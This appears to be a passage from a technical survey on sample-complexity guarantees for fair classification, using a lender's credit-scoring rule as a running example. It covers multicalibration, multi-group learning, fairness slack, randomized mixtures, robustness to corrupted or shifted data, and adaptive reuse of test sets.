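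*An Exploration of Multicalibration Uniform Convergence Bounds* (Rosenberg, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert any existing bound on the number of samples needed to make measured and true error close into a sufficient sample size for multicalibration. The conversion evaluates the existing bound at accuracy t·ε/3 within a group and failure probability δ/(4 · |G| · |Y|), where |Y| is the number of score levels, and multiplies the result by 2/s. Using a VC bound recovers the result of Shabat and colleagues, while other bounds cover some classes of infinite VC dimension.

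The recipe is convenient but needs a larger sample. Suppose we treat the lender's linear classifiers as two-level predictors, and each label goes to at least 20% of each group. For a margin of 0.1, the recipe needs 40 million applicants, even with the tightest additive form. The identity that gave the precision margin needs only 1.9 million, because it avoids both dividing the accuracy by 3 and doubling the sample.

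Rosenberg and colleagues also tested their bounds on census, criminal justice and face image data. Measured calibration errors approached the true ones as samples grew, but the bounds were loose and in some cases ranked models wrongly. Neural networks seemed to converge faster than support vector machines, although the theory predicted the reverse.

### Learning a multicalibrated score

Uniform convergence says that measured calibration errors are accurate, but every predictor in the class may be badly calibrated. Learning a good predictor is a separate problem. Researchers now measure its error as

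max over g in G of Σ_v |E[ g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y) ]|,

where p is the predictor and v runs over its possible scores. This error is weighted by group size too, so an error of ε still permits an average miscalibration of ε/0.02 in a 2% group.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) shows that when the number of groups grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because a predictor that gives everyone the average repayment rate is calibrated.

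The hard case has about m = 1/ε kinds of applicant, whose repayment probabilities rise in irregular steps. To be multicalibrated on a particular small family of groups, a predictor must learn the whole sequence of probabilities. The number of possible sequences is exponential in m, so identifying the right one takes about m units of information. Because the sequences are very similar, each applicant provides only about 1/m² units, and the predictor therefore needs about m³ applicants.

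The upper bound has a counting explanation. Calibration error is a sum of absolute values, and a separate choice of sign for each of about 1/ε score levels turns it into an ordinary average. That makes about 2^(1/ε) tests per group, and the logarithm of the total is about 1/ε + ln |G|. Dividing by ε² gives the sample size that Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, achieve:

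n of order (1/ε + ln |G|)/ε².

Earlier methods with this rate chose each score partly at random, so two identical applicants could receive different scores. Fixing the random draws in advance can ruin calibration. Suppose half of all applicants always repay and half never do. A predictor that gives repayers a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, and swaps those probabilities for defaulters, is perfectly calibrated. But a predictor that always gives all repayers one of those scores and all defaulters one of them has a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth avoid this by first estimating the repayment rates of common kinds of applicant and allowing only scores near those estimates.

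For infinite group classes, Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, compares learners that can go through the whole class with learners that can only call a subroutine returning the best-fitting group. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a weaker goal. The score must be calibrated overall, and its average error must be near zero within each group, again weighted by size. These are the best rates as of November 2026, without constants or logarithmic factors:

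| Goal | Samples, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Multicalibration, finite list of groups | ln \|G\|/ε² + 1/ε³ |
| Multicalibration, groups of VC dimension d, searching the whole class | d/ε² + 1/ε³ |
| The same, using only the subroutine | d/ε³ |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores allowed | ln \|G\|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ln \|G\|/ε² + (ln \|G\|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) |

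Lu and colleagues were surprised that random scores help with the weaker goal but not with multicalibration. The lender can't get a usable number from any of these formulas, because their constants are unspecified.

A regulator who receives a finished score must instead estimate its multicalibration error. For a score with m levels, Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² samples are enough. The method makes 2ᵐ calls to the subroutine, which is 1,024 for ten levels but more than a million for twenty. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm can reliably approximate the error in time polynomial in m and d. For some classes, learning a multicalibrated score is therefore easier than checking one.

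### One predictor that does well on every group

Besides equal rates, a lender might want predictions that are as accurate for each group as a rule trained for that group alone. Training separate rules doesn't work when groups overlap, because a self-employed 25-year-old can belong to two groups with different best rules.

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalized this goal as finding a single predictor whose loss on every group is not much larger than that of the best classifier in H for that group. For error rates, such a predictor always exists, because predicting the more likely outcome for each kind of applicant minimizes the error on every group. But this predictor may not belong to H. Rothblum and Yona characterize the losses for which a suitable predictor must exist, and give an algorithm for these losses whose sample size grows only with the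 logarithm of the number of groups.

Tosh and Hsu describe a simple method in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021). In outline, it builds a list of exceptions:

1. Start with any classifier in H.
2. Look for a group g and a classifier h such that using h inside g would lower the error rate over all applicants by more than ε.
3. If such a pair exists, put "if the applicant is in g, use h" at the top of the list and return to step 2.
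4. Otherwise stop.

Each round lowers the overall error by more than ε, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. With ε = 0.1, the finished list may contain ten pairs, and by the product rule, the logarithm of its growth function for 20,000 applicants can be ten times the 129 for a single pair. This logarithm is proportional to 1/ε, and the usual division by ε² gives a sample size of order (d_H + d_G)/ε³.

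*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) lowers this to order (d_H + d_G)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Under mild conditions on the two classes, no learner can do better, even with unlimited computation. The algorithm needs a subroutine that searches groups and classifiers together. Unless P = NP, separate subroutines for groups and for classifiers cannot efficiently replace it in general.

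Here ε is again weighted by group size, so the excess error inside a group with share s can be as large as ε/s. Keeping the excess to at most ε inside every such group takes on the order of (d_H + d_G)/(s²ε²) samples. If each applicant belongs to at most k groups and the lender can list them, on the order of (d_H + ln k)/(sε²) samples is enough. The groups defined by ten yes/no attributes meet this condition with k = 1,024. For groups with a 2% share and an excess of at most 10 percentage points, the two formulas give about 5 million and 85,000 samples, before constants and logarithms.

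Error guarantees differ in whether they hold for all groups at once. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) studies the case where each group has a classifier in H that makes no errors on it. Its bound holds with probability 1 − δ for each group separately, so it may not hold if someone picks the worst group after seeing the sample. In *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) give a bound that holds for all groups at once. This bound is at most a factor of order ln² n larger than the best error rate for a group on its own, however many groups there are.

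They also show that this mild penalty depends on random sampling. Suppose an adversary picks all n points and their labels, and the learner has to predict one randomly hidden label from the others. The penalty can then grow in proportion to the number of groups, up to about √(n/2), or about 70 for 10,000 points. There is no penalty if the groups don't overlap.

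## Carrying the guarantee over to the classifier that is chosen

The bounds above limit the gap between a measured rate and the true one. The lender also wants to know how its chosen rule compares with the best rule it could have chosen, and whether a fairness limit imposed on the sample will hold in the population.

### Why the fairness limit needs slack

Suppose the lender wants h\*, the most accurate classifier in the class whose true demographic parity gap is at most κ. Assume every classifier's measured error r(h) is within ε of its true error, and its measured gap is within η of its true gap. The lender picks ĥ, the classifier with the lowest measured error among those with a measured gap of at most κ + η.

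1. The true gap of h\* is at most κ, so its measured gap is at most κ + η and the search includes it.
2. The search preferred ĥ, so r(ĥ) ≤ r(h\*).
3. Therefore err(ĥ) ≤ r(ĥ) + ε ≤ r(h\*) + ε ≤ err(h\*) + 2ε.
4. The measured gap of ĥ is at most κ + η, so its true gap is at most κ + 2η.

With the tightest additive form and δ split over the error rate and the two acceptance rates, ε is 0.077 and η is 0.29. If κ is 5 points, the search admits any rule with a measured gap of up to 34 points, and the true gap could be as large as 64 points. Once the lender has chosen ĥ, it can get a tighter bound by adding η to the measured gap of ĥ.

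Much of the slack is unnecessary because the classifier h\* depends on the population and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule applies to it. A slack of 0.054 is then enough to keep h\* in the search at 95% overall confidence. With this slack, the error of ĥ is within 0.077 + 0.016 = 0.093 of the best, and its true gap is at most κ + 0.35.

Without any slack, the accuracy guarantee fails. Suppose the class contains only two classifiers. One has a 10% error rate and a true gap of exactly 5 points. The other approves everyone, with a 21% error rate and no gap. If the lender requires a measured gap of at most 5 points, the first classifier exceeds the limit by chance in about half of all samples, and the lender ends up approving everyone, with an error rate 11 points higher than necessary. A larger sample doesn't help, because the first classifier still exceeds the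 limit about half the time.

Requiring a measured gap of exactly zero is even worse. A rule whose true approval rate is 80% in both groups has equal measured rates in only about one sample in 300, or about one in 950 with 100,000 applicants.

A lender who omits the slack still gets a true gap of at most κ + η, but can no longer compare ĥ with h\*, only with classifiers whose true gap is at most κ − η. If κ is smaller than η, no comparison remains.

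### Why fair learners return mixtures

The lender may have no good single classifier that meets its limit. Its existing rule has a measured error of 14.9% and a gap of 13 points, while approving everyone has an error of 21% and no gap. If the limit were 5 points and the lender had to choose one of these two, it would have to approve everyone. But it could instead use the existing rule for each applicant with probability 5/13 and approve automatically otherwise, which gives a gap of 5 points and an error of 18.7%.

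Such a mixture Q is a randomized rule that picks each classifier h with probability Q(h), so its error rate and each group's acceptance rate are averages of its members' rates, weighted by Q(h). Minimizing the error under a limit on the gap is therefore a linear program over the probabilities Q(h). With two groups and one limit on their gap, some optimal mixture uses at most two classifiers.

The program has far too many variables to solve directly. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* solves it as a game between a learner and a second player who sets penalties:

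1. Attach a penalty weight to each fairness constraint, with a cap B on the total.
2. Find the single classifier that minimizes the measured error plus the weighted violations. For demographic parity this is ordinary classification with adjusted costs. When the minority is 10% of applicants, a discount of 0.09 on each minority approval goes with a surcharge of 0.01 on each majority approval.
3. Raise the weights of violated constraints and lower the others.
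4. Repeat, and return the mixture that gives equal probability to the classifier from each round.

A single round tends to produce a classifier that is either too unfair or too inaccurate, but the average over rounds converges. Stopping early adds an optimization error to the guarantee. If neither player can gain more than ν by deviating, the measured error is within 2ν of the best and the constraints are violated by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. For the lender, the proof guarantees that these amounts fall to 2 percentage points and 1 percentage point within 2.7 billion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and the fairness gerrymandering experiment in the last section needed only 13 rounds.

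Some lenders will not want chance to decide who gets a loan. For them, the paper suggests trying a grid of penalty values and keeping one classifier, though this loses some accuracy or fairness. In experiments on four data sets, the grid's test results closely matched those of the mixtures. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension. With four groups it has three, or six for equalized odds, and the paper describes searching it as too computationally demanding.

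### When a mixture costs nothing

When a rate is linear in the mixture, meaning that the mixture's rate is the average of its members' rates, the margin for the members also holds for the mixture, as it did for the randomized rules in the section on group rates. This is true however many classifiers the mixture contains and however the learner used the sample to choose them. A majority vote is a new classifier outside H, so the labelings that majority votes can produce must be counted separately.

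Precision is not linear in the mixture, but it is the ratio of two rates that are, so the earlier margin for precision, ε divided by the measured acceptance rate, also covers mixtures. Mixtures are harder to control when a nonlinear function is applied to each person's approval probability before averaging.

### Elicited fairness: a loss that is not linear

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, replace group rates with people's judgments about pairs. They show a stakeholder two individuals and ask whether a fair rule must treat them alike, must treat one at least as well as the other, or need do neither. Let w(x, x′) be the share of stakeholders who think x′ deserves to be treated at least as well as x, and let q(x) be the probability that the mixture approves x. The violation for the pair is

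w(x, x′) · max(0, q(x) − q(x′) − γ),

where γ is a tolerance. The loss is the average violation over pairs.

Even when this loss is measured accurately for single classifiers, its measured value for a mixture can be far from the true one. Suppose everyone agrees that all applicants deserve equal treatment, and γ is zero. Take two classifiers that each approve half of the sample and half of the population. They disagree about every sampled applicant and agree about everyone else. Each has a loss of 1/4 on the sample and 1/4 in the population, so both measurements are exact. An equal mixture of the two gives every sampled applicant a 50% chance of approval, so its measured loss is zero, but its true loss is still 1/4.

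The proof by Jung and colleagues therefore has to cover the mixtures themselves. There are infinitely many, even on a fixed pool of people, because the probabilities vary continuously. The proof replaces each mixture with a sparse one:

1. Fix the pool of real and ghost applicants, and draw k classifiers at random from the mixture.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, if k is large enough, some draw reproduces q(x) − q(x′) to within ε′ for every pair in the pool at once.
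3. On the pool, H produces at most Π_H(2n) labelings, so there are at most Π_H(2n)ᵏ sparse mixtures to consider. Sauer's lemma bounds this number.
4. A union bound over the sparse mixtures finishes the proof as before.

The printed constants are wrong. Replacing a mixture with a sparse one can change the loss on each half of the pool by ε′, so a gap of ε/2 between the halves can shrink to ε/2 − 2ε′. The paper instead gives ε/2 + ε′. It then sets ε′ = ε/2, which would leave no gap, and states a k that is 1/64 of what its own lemma requires.

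The argument works with ε′ = ε/8 and the usual coin flips within pairs. It is also cheaper to approximate each person's approval probability than each pair's difference. The probability that some mixture's loss is off by more than ε is then at most

4 · Π_H(2n)ᵏ · exp(−nε²/32), with k just above 128 · ln(4n)/ε².

Since k grows like 1/ε², the sample size grows like 1/ε⁴. For the lender's class and ε = 0.1, the sample size is about 290 billion applicants, compared with 300 million using the printed constants.

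This particular loss does not need sparse mixtures. The function max(0, ·) never magnifies a difference between two inputs. A standard contraction inequality, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* uses for a different step, therefore allows the proof to drop the function when bounding the Rademacher complexity. The remaining expression is linear in the mixture, so its largest value occurs at a single classifier. Averaging over all ways of dividing the n people into disjoint pairs takes care of the overlap between pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every mixture's true loss exceeds its measured loss by at most

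4 · √(ln Π_H(n)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For a margin of 0.1, the lender needs about 180,000 applicants. This loss can never exceed 0.25, so a margin of 0.1 is a modest guarantee, and the margin of 0.36 at 10,000 applicants guarantees nothing.

These figures assume that stakeholders have judged every pair. If they judge only a random selection, that adds another sampling error. Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates about 50 pairs of criminal records each, and reported results only for the training data.

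### Average individual fairness: sampling people and tasks

An applicant may face many decisions, from different lenders or for different products. In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) require everyone's error rate, averaged over such tasks, to be about the same. The people and the tasks are both drawn at random, and the learner sees n people with their correct labels on m tasks. It must produce a mixture for each of these tasks and a method for handling new tasks.

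The definition allows a share β of people to have error rates more than α away from a common value. A tiny change in one person's error rate can move that person across the limit, so the contraction argument does not apply directly. The proof instead uses sparse mixtures and relaxes the limit at each step. The algorithm keeps every sampled person within 3α, and the guarantee for new people is 5α. The overall error rate is linear in the mixtures, so bounding it does not require these steps.

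The required number of people is of order m · d/(α²β²), up to logarithmic factors. Suppose there are 50 tasks, the lender uses its linear class for each, and it wants 90% of people to be within 10 points of the common rate (so α is 0.02). With the proof's constants, this requires about two trillion people. The number is larger than necessary because the proof approximates the mixture for each task separately, although the definition involves only the average over tasks. Approximating only the average takes about as many classifiers in total as the proof draws for each task, and reduces the requirement to about 27 billion people.

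Generalizing to new tasks takes a different argument, which does not require counting labelings. In each round, the algorithm adjusts weights on the sampled people using a fresh batch of tasks. The weights at the start of the round do not depend on this batch, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. For a new task, the algorithm trains one classifier with each round's weights and mixes these classifiers.

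In an experiment with 200 neighborhoods and 50 tasks, the test results followed the training results, with somewhat higher error and unfairness. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous at that size.

### Lexicographic fairness: sorting the group errors

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) minimize the error of the worst-off group. Among the classifiers that achieve this minimum, they minimize the error of the second-worst group, and so on. Each group's error is linear in the mixture, so the margins for group errors apply unchanged to mixtures. The difficulty is that each step depends on a minimum that the learner has only estimated.

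Their example has three groups and two classifiers. The first has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the second, say, 50.2%, 0% and 50%. Only the first minimizes the worst error. If the learner overestimates that minimum by 0.1 points, it also admits an equal mixture of the two, with errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%, which lowers the second-worst error from 50% to 25%. A learner that then holds the second-worst error at 25% must accept a third error of about 25%, where the exact solution had 0%. An arbitrarily small overestimate can have the same effect if the second classifier's 50.2% is replaced by a value close enough to 50%.

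Diana and colleagues respond by changing the definition of approximate fairness. A classifier qualifies if it meets the requirements for some choice of small relaxations, so it need not match the exact solution's errors one by one. They also limit the sum of the j largest errors instead of the j-th largest error. Mixing classifiers that each meet a limit on the j-th largest error can produce one that breaks it. For example, with two groups, classifiers with error pairs of (50%, 0%) and (0%, 50%) both have a second-largest error of zero, but an equal mixture has 25%. A limit on the sum still holds after mixing because the sum is the maximum of several linear functions.

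If every group error is within b of its true value, a classifier that is fair to within α on the sample, down to the ℓ-th worst group, is fair to within α + 2ℓb in the population. The factor of 2 arises as it does in 2ε, because the chosen classifier's sum of ℓ group errors and the best attainable sum can each be off by ℓb. For the lender's two groups, b is 0.21 and the extra term, which applies to a sum of two error rates, is 0.86. Using each group's own margin instead of b lowers the term to 0.59.

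### Choosing on one half and certifying on the other

The lender can also choose its rule on half of the records and measure it on the other half. Because the second half plays no part in the choice, Hoeffding's inequality applies regardless of the class, the learner or how the lender searched. With 5,000 records in each half, the margin is 0.019 for the error rate and 0.064 for the demographic parity gap, instead of 0.076 and 0.29. A rule with a measured error of 14.9% on the second half has a true error of at most 16.8%, which is lower than the error of approving everyone.

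The table gives the number of applicants needed at 95% confidence for each guarantee separately, assuming the minority is 10% of each half.

| Guarantee | Choose and certify on all records | Choose on half, certify on half |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the chosen rule known to within 5 points | 25,200 | 1,480 |
| Error known to within 2 points | 185,000 | 9,220 |
| Demographic parity gap known to within 10 points | 110,000 | 4,100 |
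| Gap known to within 5 points | 500,000 | 16,400 |
| Error within 10 points of the best rule in the class | 8,200 | 16,400 |

Splitting the sample gives the smaller margin for certifying the chosen rule at every sample size. It leaves the lender less data for choosing the rule, but the loss is small even in the hard case that Kontorovich and Pinelis constructed. There, halving the sample raises the average excess error from 0.54 to about 0.76 points, while the margin on the certified error rate shrinks by 5.7 points.

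The comparison reverses in the last row, where using all records is better at every sample size, because a guarantee of closeness to the best rule depends on the data used for choosing. Using all records also becomes attractive for certification once the difference in margins is too small to matter. That difference falls below one point at about 490,000 applicants for the error rate and 11 million for the gap.

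Using all n records is also better when the lender has a short list of rules written in advance. With M rules, a union bound that uses all the records gives a smaller margin than a half-and-half split whenever M is below 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence.

The lender can also combine the two methods by using the first half to produce 20 candidates, one for each of 20 fairness limits, and measuring them all on the second half. The union bound widens the gap margin only from 0.064 to 0.086. A mixture's signed gap is the average of the candidates' signed gaps, weighted by the mixing probabilities, so the same margin covers every mixture of the 20. The lender can therefore also use the second half to set the mixing probabilities without invalidating the certificate.

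## When the data are corrupted, shifted or reused

Every margin so far depends on four assumptions about the lender's records. The formulas give the same numbers whether or not these assumptions hold, so the lender has to check them separately.

| Assumption | Example of a breach | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants are independent draws | One household applies five times | Duplicate records, or error rates that differ between branches by more than chance allows |
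| Future applicants come from the same population | A recession | In new applicants' features at once, but in repayments only after the loans fall due |
| Outcomes and group records are correct | A branch enters the wrong group | Possibly nowhere in the data; checking some records against original documents can find it |
| The class was fixed in advance | The lender adds a feature after seeing the results | Only in a log of everything the lender tried |

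Dependence between records is the easiest violation to quantify. If every applicant appeared five times, the 10,000 records would describe only 2,000 people, and the margin for one fixed rule would be 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.4.

Once the lender starts using its rule, it learns repayment outcomes only for the people it approves. If rejected applicants become better risks, the lender will not detect the shift unless it also lends to a few of them at random.

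### A few corrupted records

Konstantinov and Lampert assume the worst about bad records. Each record is independently selected with probability α, and an adversary who knows the population, the clean data and the learning method replaces the selected records with anything. The learner sees the whole sample but cannot tell which records the adversary changed. A guarantee against this adversary also covers typing errors, forged applications and biased record-keeping, provided they affect records at random.

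Compare each group's acceptance rate in the full sample with its rate among the unmarked records, and add the differences for the two groups. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, for large enough n and with high probability, this sum is below

2α / (P₀/3 + α)

for every classifier at once, where P₀ is the minority's share of the population. For α = 1% and P₀ = 10%, the term is 0.46. The lender has to add it to the margin for clean data, and a larger sample does not shrink it.

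Most of the 0.46 comes from loose constants. If m of the c₀ minority records in the sample are bad, they can change the minority's measured rate by at most m/c₀. With α = 1%, the probability that the lender has at most 120 bad records is about 98%. Even if all of them are among its 1,000 minority records, the measured gap changes by at most 0.12. The existing rule has a measured gap of 13 points, and its gap among clean records could be from about 4 to 18 points, before allowing for sampling error.

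#### Why some of the damage is unavoidable

The same paper proves that no learning method can avoid all of the damage. For some finite class of classifiers, whatever the method, there is a population and an adversary for which, with probability at least 1/2, the chosen classifier's error exceeds that of a better one in the class by at least α/(1−α), and its demographic parity gap exceeds that classifier's by at least

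α / (2P₀(1−P₀)(1−α)).

For the lender's numbers, this is 1.0 point of error and 5.6 points of gap at any sample size. Both bounds have a cap, which matters only for very small groups.

The proof uses four kinds of applicant and two possible populations:

1. In both populations, 89.5% of applicants are majority repayers of kind 1, and 9.5% are minority defaulters of kind 2.
2. Kinds 3 and 4 make up about 0.5% each. In population A, kind 3 are minority repayers and kind 4 are majority defaulters. In population B it is the other way round.
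3. The class contains two classifiers. Both approve kind 1 and reject kind 2. One also approves kind 3, which is right in A, and the other approves kind 4, which is right in B.
4. The adversary turns each marked record into one of kind 3 or kind 4, with the group and outcome that kind has in the other population.
5. Half of the kind 3 records now show minority repayers and half show majority defaulters, and the same is true of kind 4. The corrupted data have the same distribution in both populations, so the learner picks the wrong classifier at least half the time in one of them.

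The result is less alarming for the lender than it sounds, because in this construction the better classifier already has a gap of 94.4 points, against 100 for the worse one. The theorem also does not cover fairness in classes that contain a constant classifier, as the lender's does, because approving everyone produces no gap however corrupt the data. The lender still cannot count on a rule that is both fair and accurate.

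Error rates may not reveal the problem either. In a different construction, the learner ends up with a classifier that has the lowest true error in the class, but its gap is at least α/(2P₀), or 5 points, larger than that of an equally accurate classifier.

#### Why rare groups suffer most

One hundred bad records are 1% of the lender's sample, but they could be 10% of its minority records. The damage therefore grows roughly in proportion to α/P₀. The table is for α = 1% and unlimited data.

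| Minority share | Unavoidable excess gap | Largest shift in a measured gap, by direct count | The published term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 11 points |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 9.2 points | 46 points |
| 2% | 26 points | 34 points | over 100 points |

For a group with a share of 0.5%, the adversary can leave the learner with a 100-point gap even though a classifier with no gap was available. For equal opportunity, the relevant share is that of minority repayers, which is 7% for the lender, so the unavoidable excess is 7.2 points.

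Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that strict data collection may be necessary, and cite evidence that even a small trusted data set helps. For a fixed rule, the lender could verify 2,000 randomly chosen records that were not used to choose the rule. About 200 of them would be from minority applicants, and Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin of 0.10 for the gap, regardless of what happened to the other records.

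### Several sources, some of them bad

Knowing where each record came from can get around the impossibility result. Iofinova and colleagues assume that the data arrive from N sources, such as a lender's branches, and that more than half of the sources are clean. The rest may contain anything. Their FLEA algorithm filters the sources before training:

1. For each pair of sources, find the largest difference in measured error over all classifiers in the class, and the largest difference in measured demographic parity gap. Add these to the difference in the groups' shares to get the pair's score.
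2. For each source, sort its scores against all the sources, including the score of zero against itself. With five sources, take the third smallest.
3. Keep the three sources for which this number is lowest, merge them, and train any fair learner on the result.

A clean source resembles at least two other clean sources, so its third-smallest score is low. A source with harmful changes can resemble itself and one other bad source, but its third-smallest score comes from a clean source and is high. An adversary can still get a corrupted source past this test by making it resemble a clean one, but then every classifier has nearly the same error and gap on it as on clean data, so it does little harm.

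Uniform convergence keeps every classifier's measured rates close to the true ones in each clean source, so no classifier can reveal a large difference between two clean sources. Iofinova and colleagues prove that, given enough data, errors and gaps measured on the filtered data converge to the true ones for the whole class, but they do not say how much data is enough. If the clean sources differ slightly from the target population, a corresponding error remains.

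Finding the largest difference exactly is computationally intractable, so FLEA approximates it by training classifiers. To compare errors, it flips the labels of one source, merges the two sources, and fits an ordinary classifier. To compare gaps, it fits a classifier to predict group membership in one source and the opposite in the other.

The experiments treated the bad sources in eleven ways. Ten manipulated the data, for example by flipping labels or swapping group records, and one left it unchanged. The table gives the worst accuracy and the worst gap over all eleven.

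| Data and classifier | No filter | FLEA | Clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, 2 of 5 sources bad, linear | 66.2% accuracy, 22.4-point gap | 70.2%, 2.1 | 70.3%, 1.8 |
| Adult census, 2 of 5 bad, boosted trees | 66.2%, 13.1 | 77.9%, 7.9 | 78.5%, 6.7 |
| German Credit, 2 of 5 bad, linear | 58.0%, 21.3 | 65.9%, 6.6 | 67.3%, 5.6 |
| US census by state, 25 of 51 bad, linear | 58.2%, 26.1 | 74.0%, 5.8 | 75.1%, 0.4 |

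FLEA undoes most of the damage from the bad sources. The theory does not cover the boosted trees, because the filter compared sources using only linear classifiers. The linear results on Adult are also weak in absolute terms, since predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time and have no fairness gap. None of the manipulations was designed to get past this filter.

An earlier filter by some of the same researchers dropped a source only when its errors differed from those of other sources by more than a VC bound allows. It had almost no effect with linear classifiers, but with boosted trees on Adult it raised the worst accuracy from 66.2% to 77.5% and cut the worst gap from 13.1 to 9.1 points, close to FLEA's results. For five branches with 2,000 of the lender's applicants each, the filter would drop a branch only if its error rate for some rule differed from that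 of other branches by more than 55 points. FLEA ranks the sources instead of using a threshold, and relies on the VC bound only in its proof.

With five branches, FLEA discards two even if all are honest. Because each branch would have only about 200 minority applicants, the existing rule's measured gap would typically differ by 5 points between two honest branches. The largest difference across all classifiers in the class would be even bigger, and could make a modest manipulation hard to detect.

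### A different population

If no event's probability differs by more than η between the old and new populations, every error rate changes by at most η, and the lender can account for the shift by adding η to its margin. A group's acceptance rate can change by more than η. Suppose minority members make up 10% of applicants and 65% of them are approved, so approved minority members are 6.5% of all applicants. With η = 2 percentage points, 2 of those 6.5 points could become rejections, and the minority's acceptance rate would fall from 65% to 45%. The lender cannot determine η from old records alone.

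Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask which guarantees still hold without any such limit. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool developed at well-funded hospitals and then used on a rural population that supplied no data. Similarly, suppose the lender has records from 20 regions and wants to expand into another.

No absolute guarantee is possible without some link between the regions. For example, suppose mortgage debt and other debt rise and fall together in all 20 regions. A rule that uses one and a rule that uses the other would then make the same decisions there, so the records give no reason to prefer either. But the two rules could make different decisions for half of the applicants in the new region.

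The guarantee is therefore relative to other classifiers in the class. It assumes that at least one of them has error at most α in every observed region (α is an error rate here, not a share of corrupted records). For a somewhat larger limit β, the survivors are the classifiers with error at most β in every observed region. With high probability, the learned classifier's error in any new region is at most ε higher than the worst survivor's error there. So the learned classifier transfers well if all the survivors do, but the guarantee is uninformative if one of them fails badly.

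The simplest method draws a sample from each region and rejects any classifier whose measured error exceeds (α + β)/2 in any of them. A relative form of the growth-function bound shows that, with enough data, this never rejects the good classifier and never keeps one with a true error above β. Any remaining classifier will do. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of records needed for k regions is of order

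k · (d + ln(1/δ)) · β/(β − α)².

For α = 15% and β = 20%, that is about 21,000 with 20 regions and 104,000 with 100 regions, before constants and logarithms.

Dwork and colleagues found that 1/γ replaces k in the formula if survivors may exceed the limit in a fraction γ of the regions. For γ = 10%, the figure is about 10,000 however many regions there are. The learner picks regions at random, draws a small batch from each, then counts how often each classifier's error on a batch is too high. The learner soon detects a classifier that fails in more than a tenth of the regions. More classifiers survive under this looser rule, so the guarantee is weaker whenever one of the additional survivors does badly in the new region.

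The lender cannot compute the guarantee in advance, because it depends on errors in the new region, where nobody has repaid yet. Without repayment data, the lender can still check how often the surviving classifiers disagree about applicants there. If they disagree often, at least one of them is often wrong, but rare disagreement is only mildly reassuring, since they may all be making the same mistakes.

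Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a few labeled records from the new region do not reduce the number needed from the old regions. Records from the new region start to help only when there are about enough of them to learn from that region alone, which takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² records, or 5,200 for ε = 5 points. Testing a finished rule in the new region to within 5 points takes only 738 labeled applicants.

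### Using the same test set again and again

Suppose the lender sets aside 5,000 records for testing. The margin is 1.9 points for one fixed rule and 3.3 points for 1,000 rules written in advance. These margins no longer hold if earlier test results influence later rules, and the test estimates can then be off by much more.

Suppose applicants are equally likely to repay or default, and a lender tests 1,000 rules that guess at random. Each rule gets about 50% of the test records right, give or take 0.7 percentage points. The lender reverses every rule that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will be right on about 64% of the test records but only 50% of new applicants. The test overstates the vote's accuracy by 14 points, even though the lender tested only 1,001 rules.

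The union bound still works here if it counts every rule that could have been the final one. Each of the 1,000 results determined whether a rule was reversed, so there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes, and the margin is 26 points. The margin depends on k itself when a rule is built from k yes-or-no results, whereas it depends on ln k for k rules fixed in advance.

The uniform bound over a class limits this loss. If every rule the lender tries is linear, the tightest additive form of the bound is 10.4 points on 5,000 records, however many tests the lender runs and however it reacts to them. This is tighter than the bound from counting possible outcomes once the lender has seen about 150 yes-or-no results. The uniform bound for linear rules does not apply to the majority vote in the example, because that vote is not a linear rule.

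#### Giving vaguer answers

Another remedy is to reveal less about the test set. If the lender had seen each score rounded to the nearest 5 points, nearly all 1,000 would have been 50%, and the vote would have contained almost no information about the test set.

Rounding works against a careless analyst but can fail against a determined one. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, prove that any deterministic way of answering can be forced into an error above 0.1 after on the order of n log n questions. For a method that sees only a question's values on the test records, as rounding does, the attack goes roughly as follows:

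1. The analyst lists every test set that is consistent with the answers so far.
2. It looks for a question to which about half of these test sets would give one answer and half another. With rounding, this might be a question whose true rate is near 52.5%, where the answer tips between 50% and 55%.
3. The answer rules out about half of the list, and the analyst repeats the process until one test set remains.
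4. It then asks what share of people are in that test set. The data say 100%, but if the population is 20 times the size of the test set, the truth is 5%.

For 5,000 records from a population of 100,000, this takes roughly 83,000 questions. Adding random noise to the answers keeps them accurate for on the order of n² questions, because the noise hides the small differences that identify individual records. In the lender's example, normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 points on each score would reduce the vote's apparent accuracy from 64% to about 55%.

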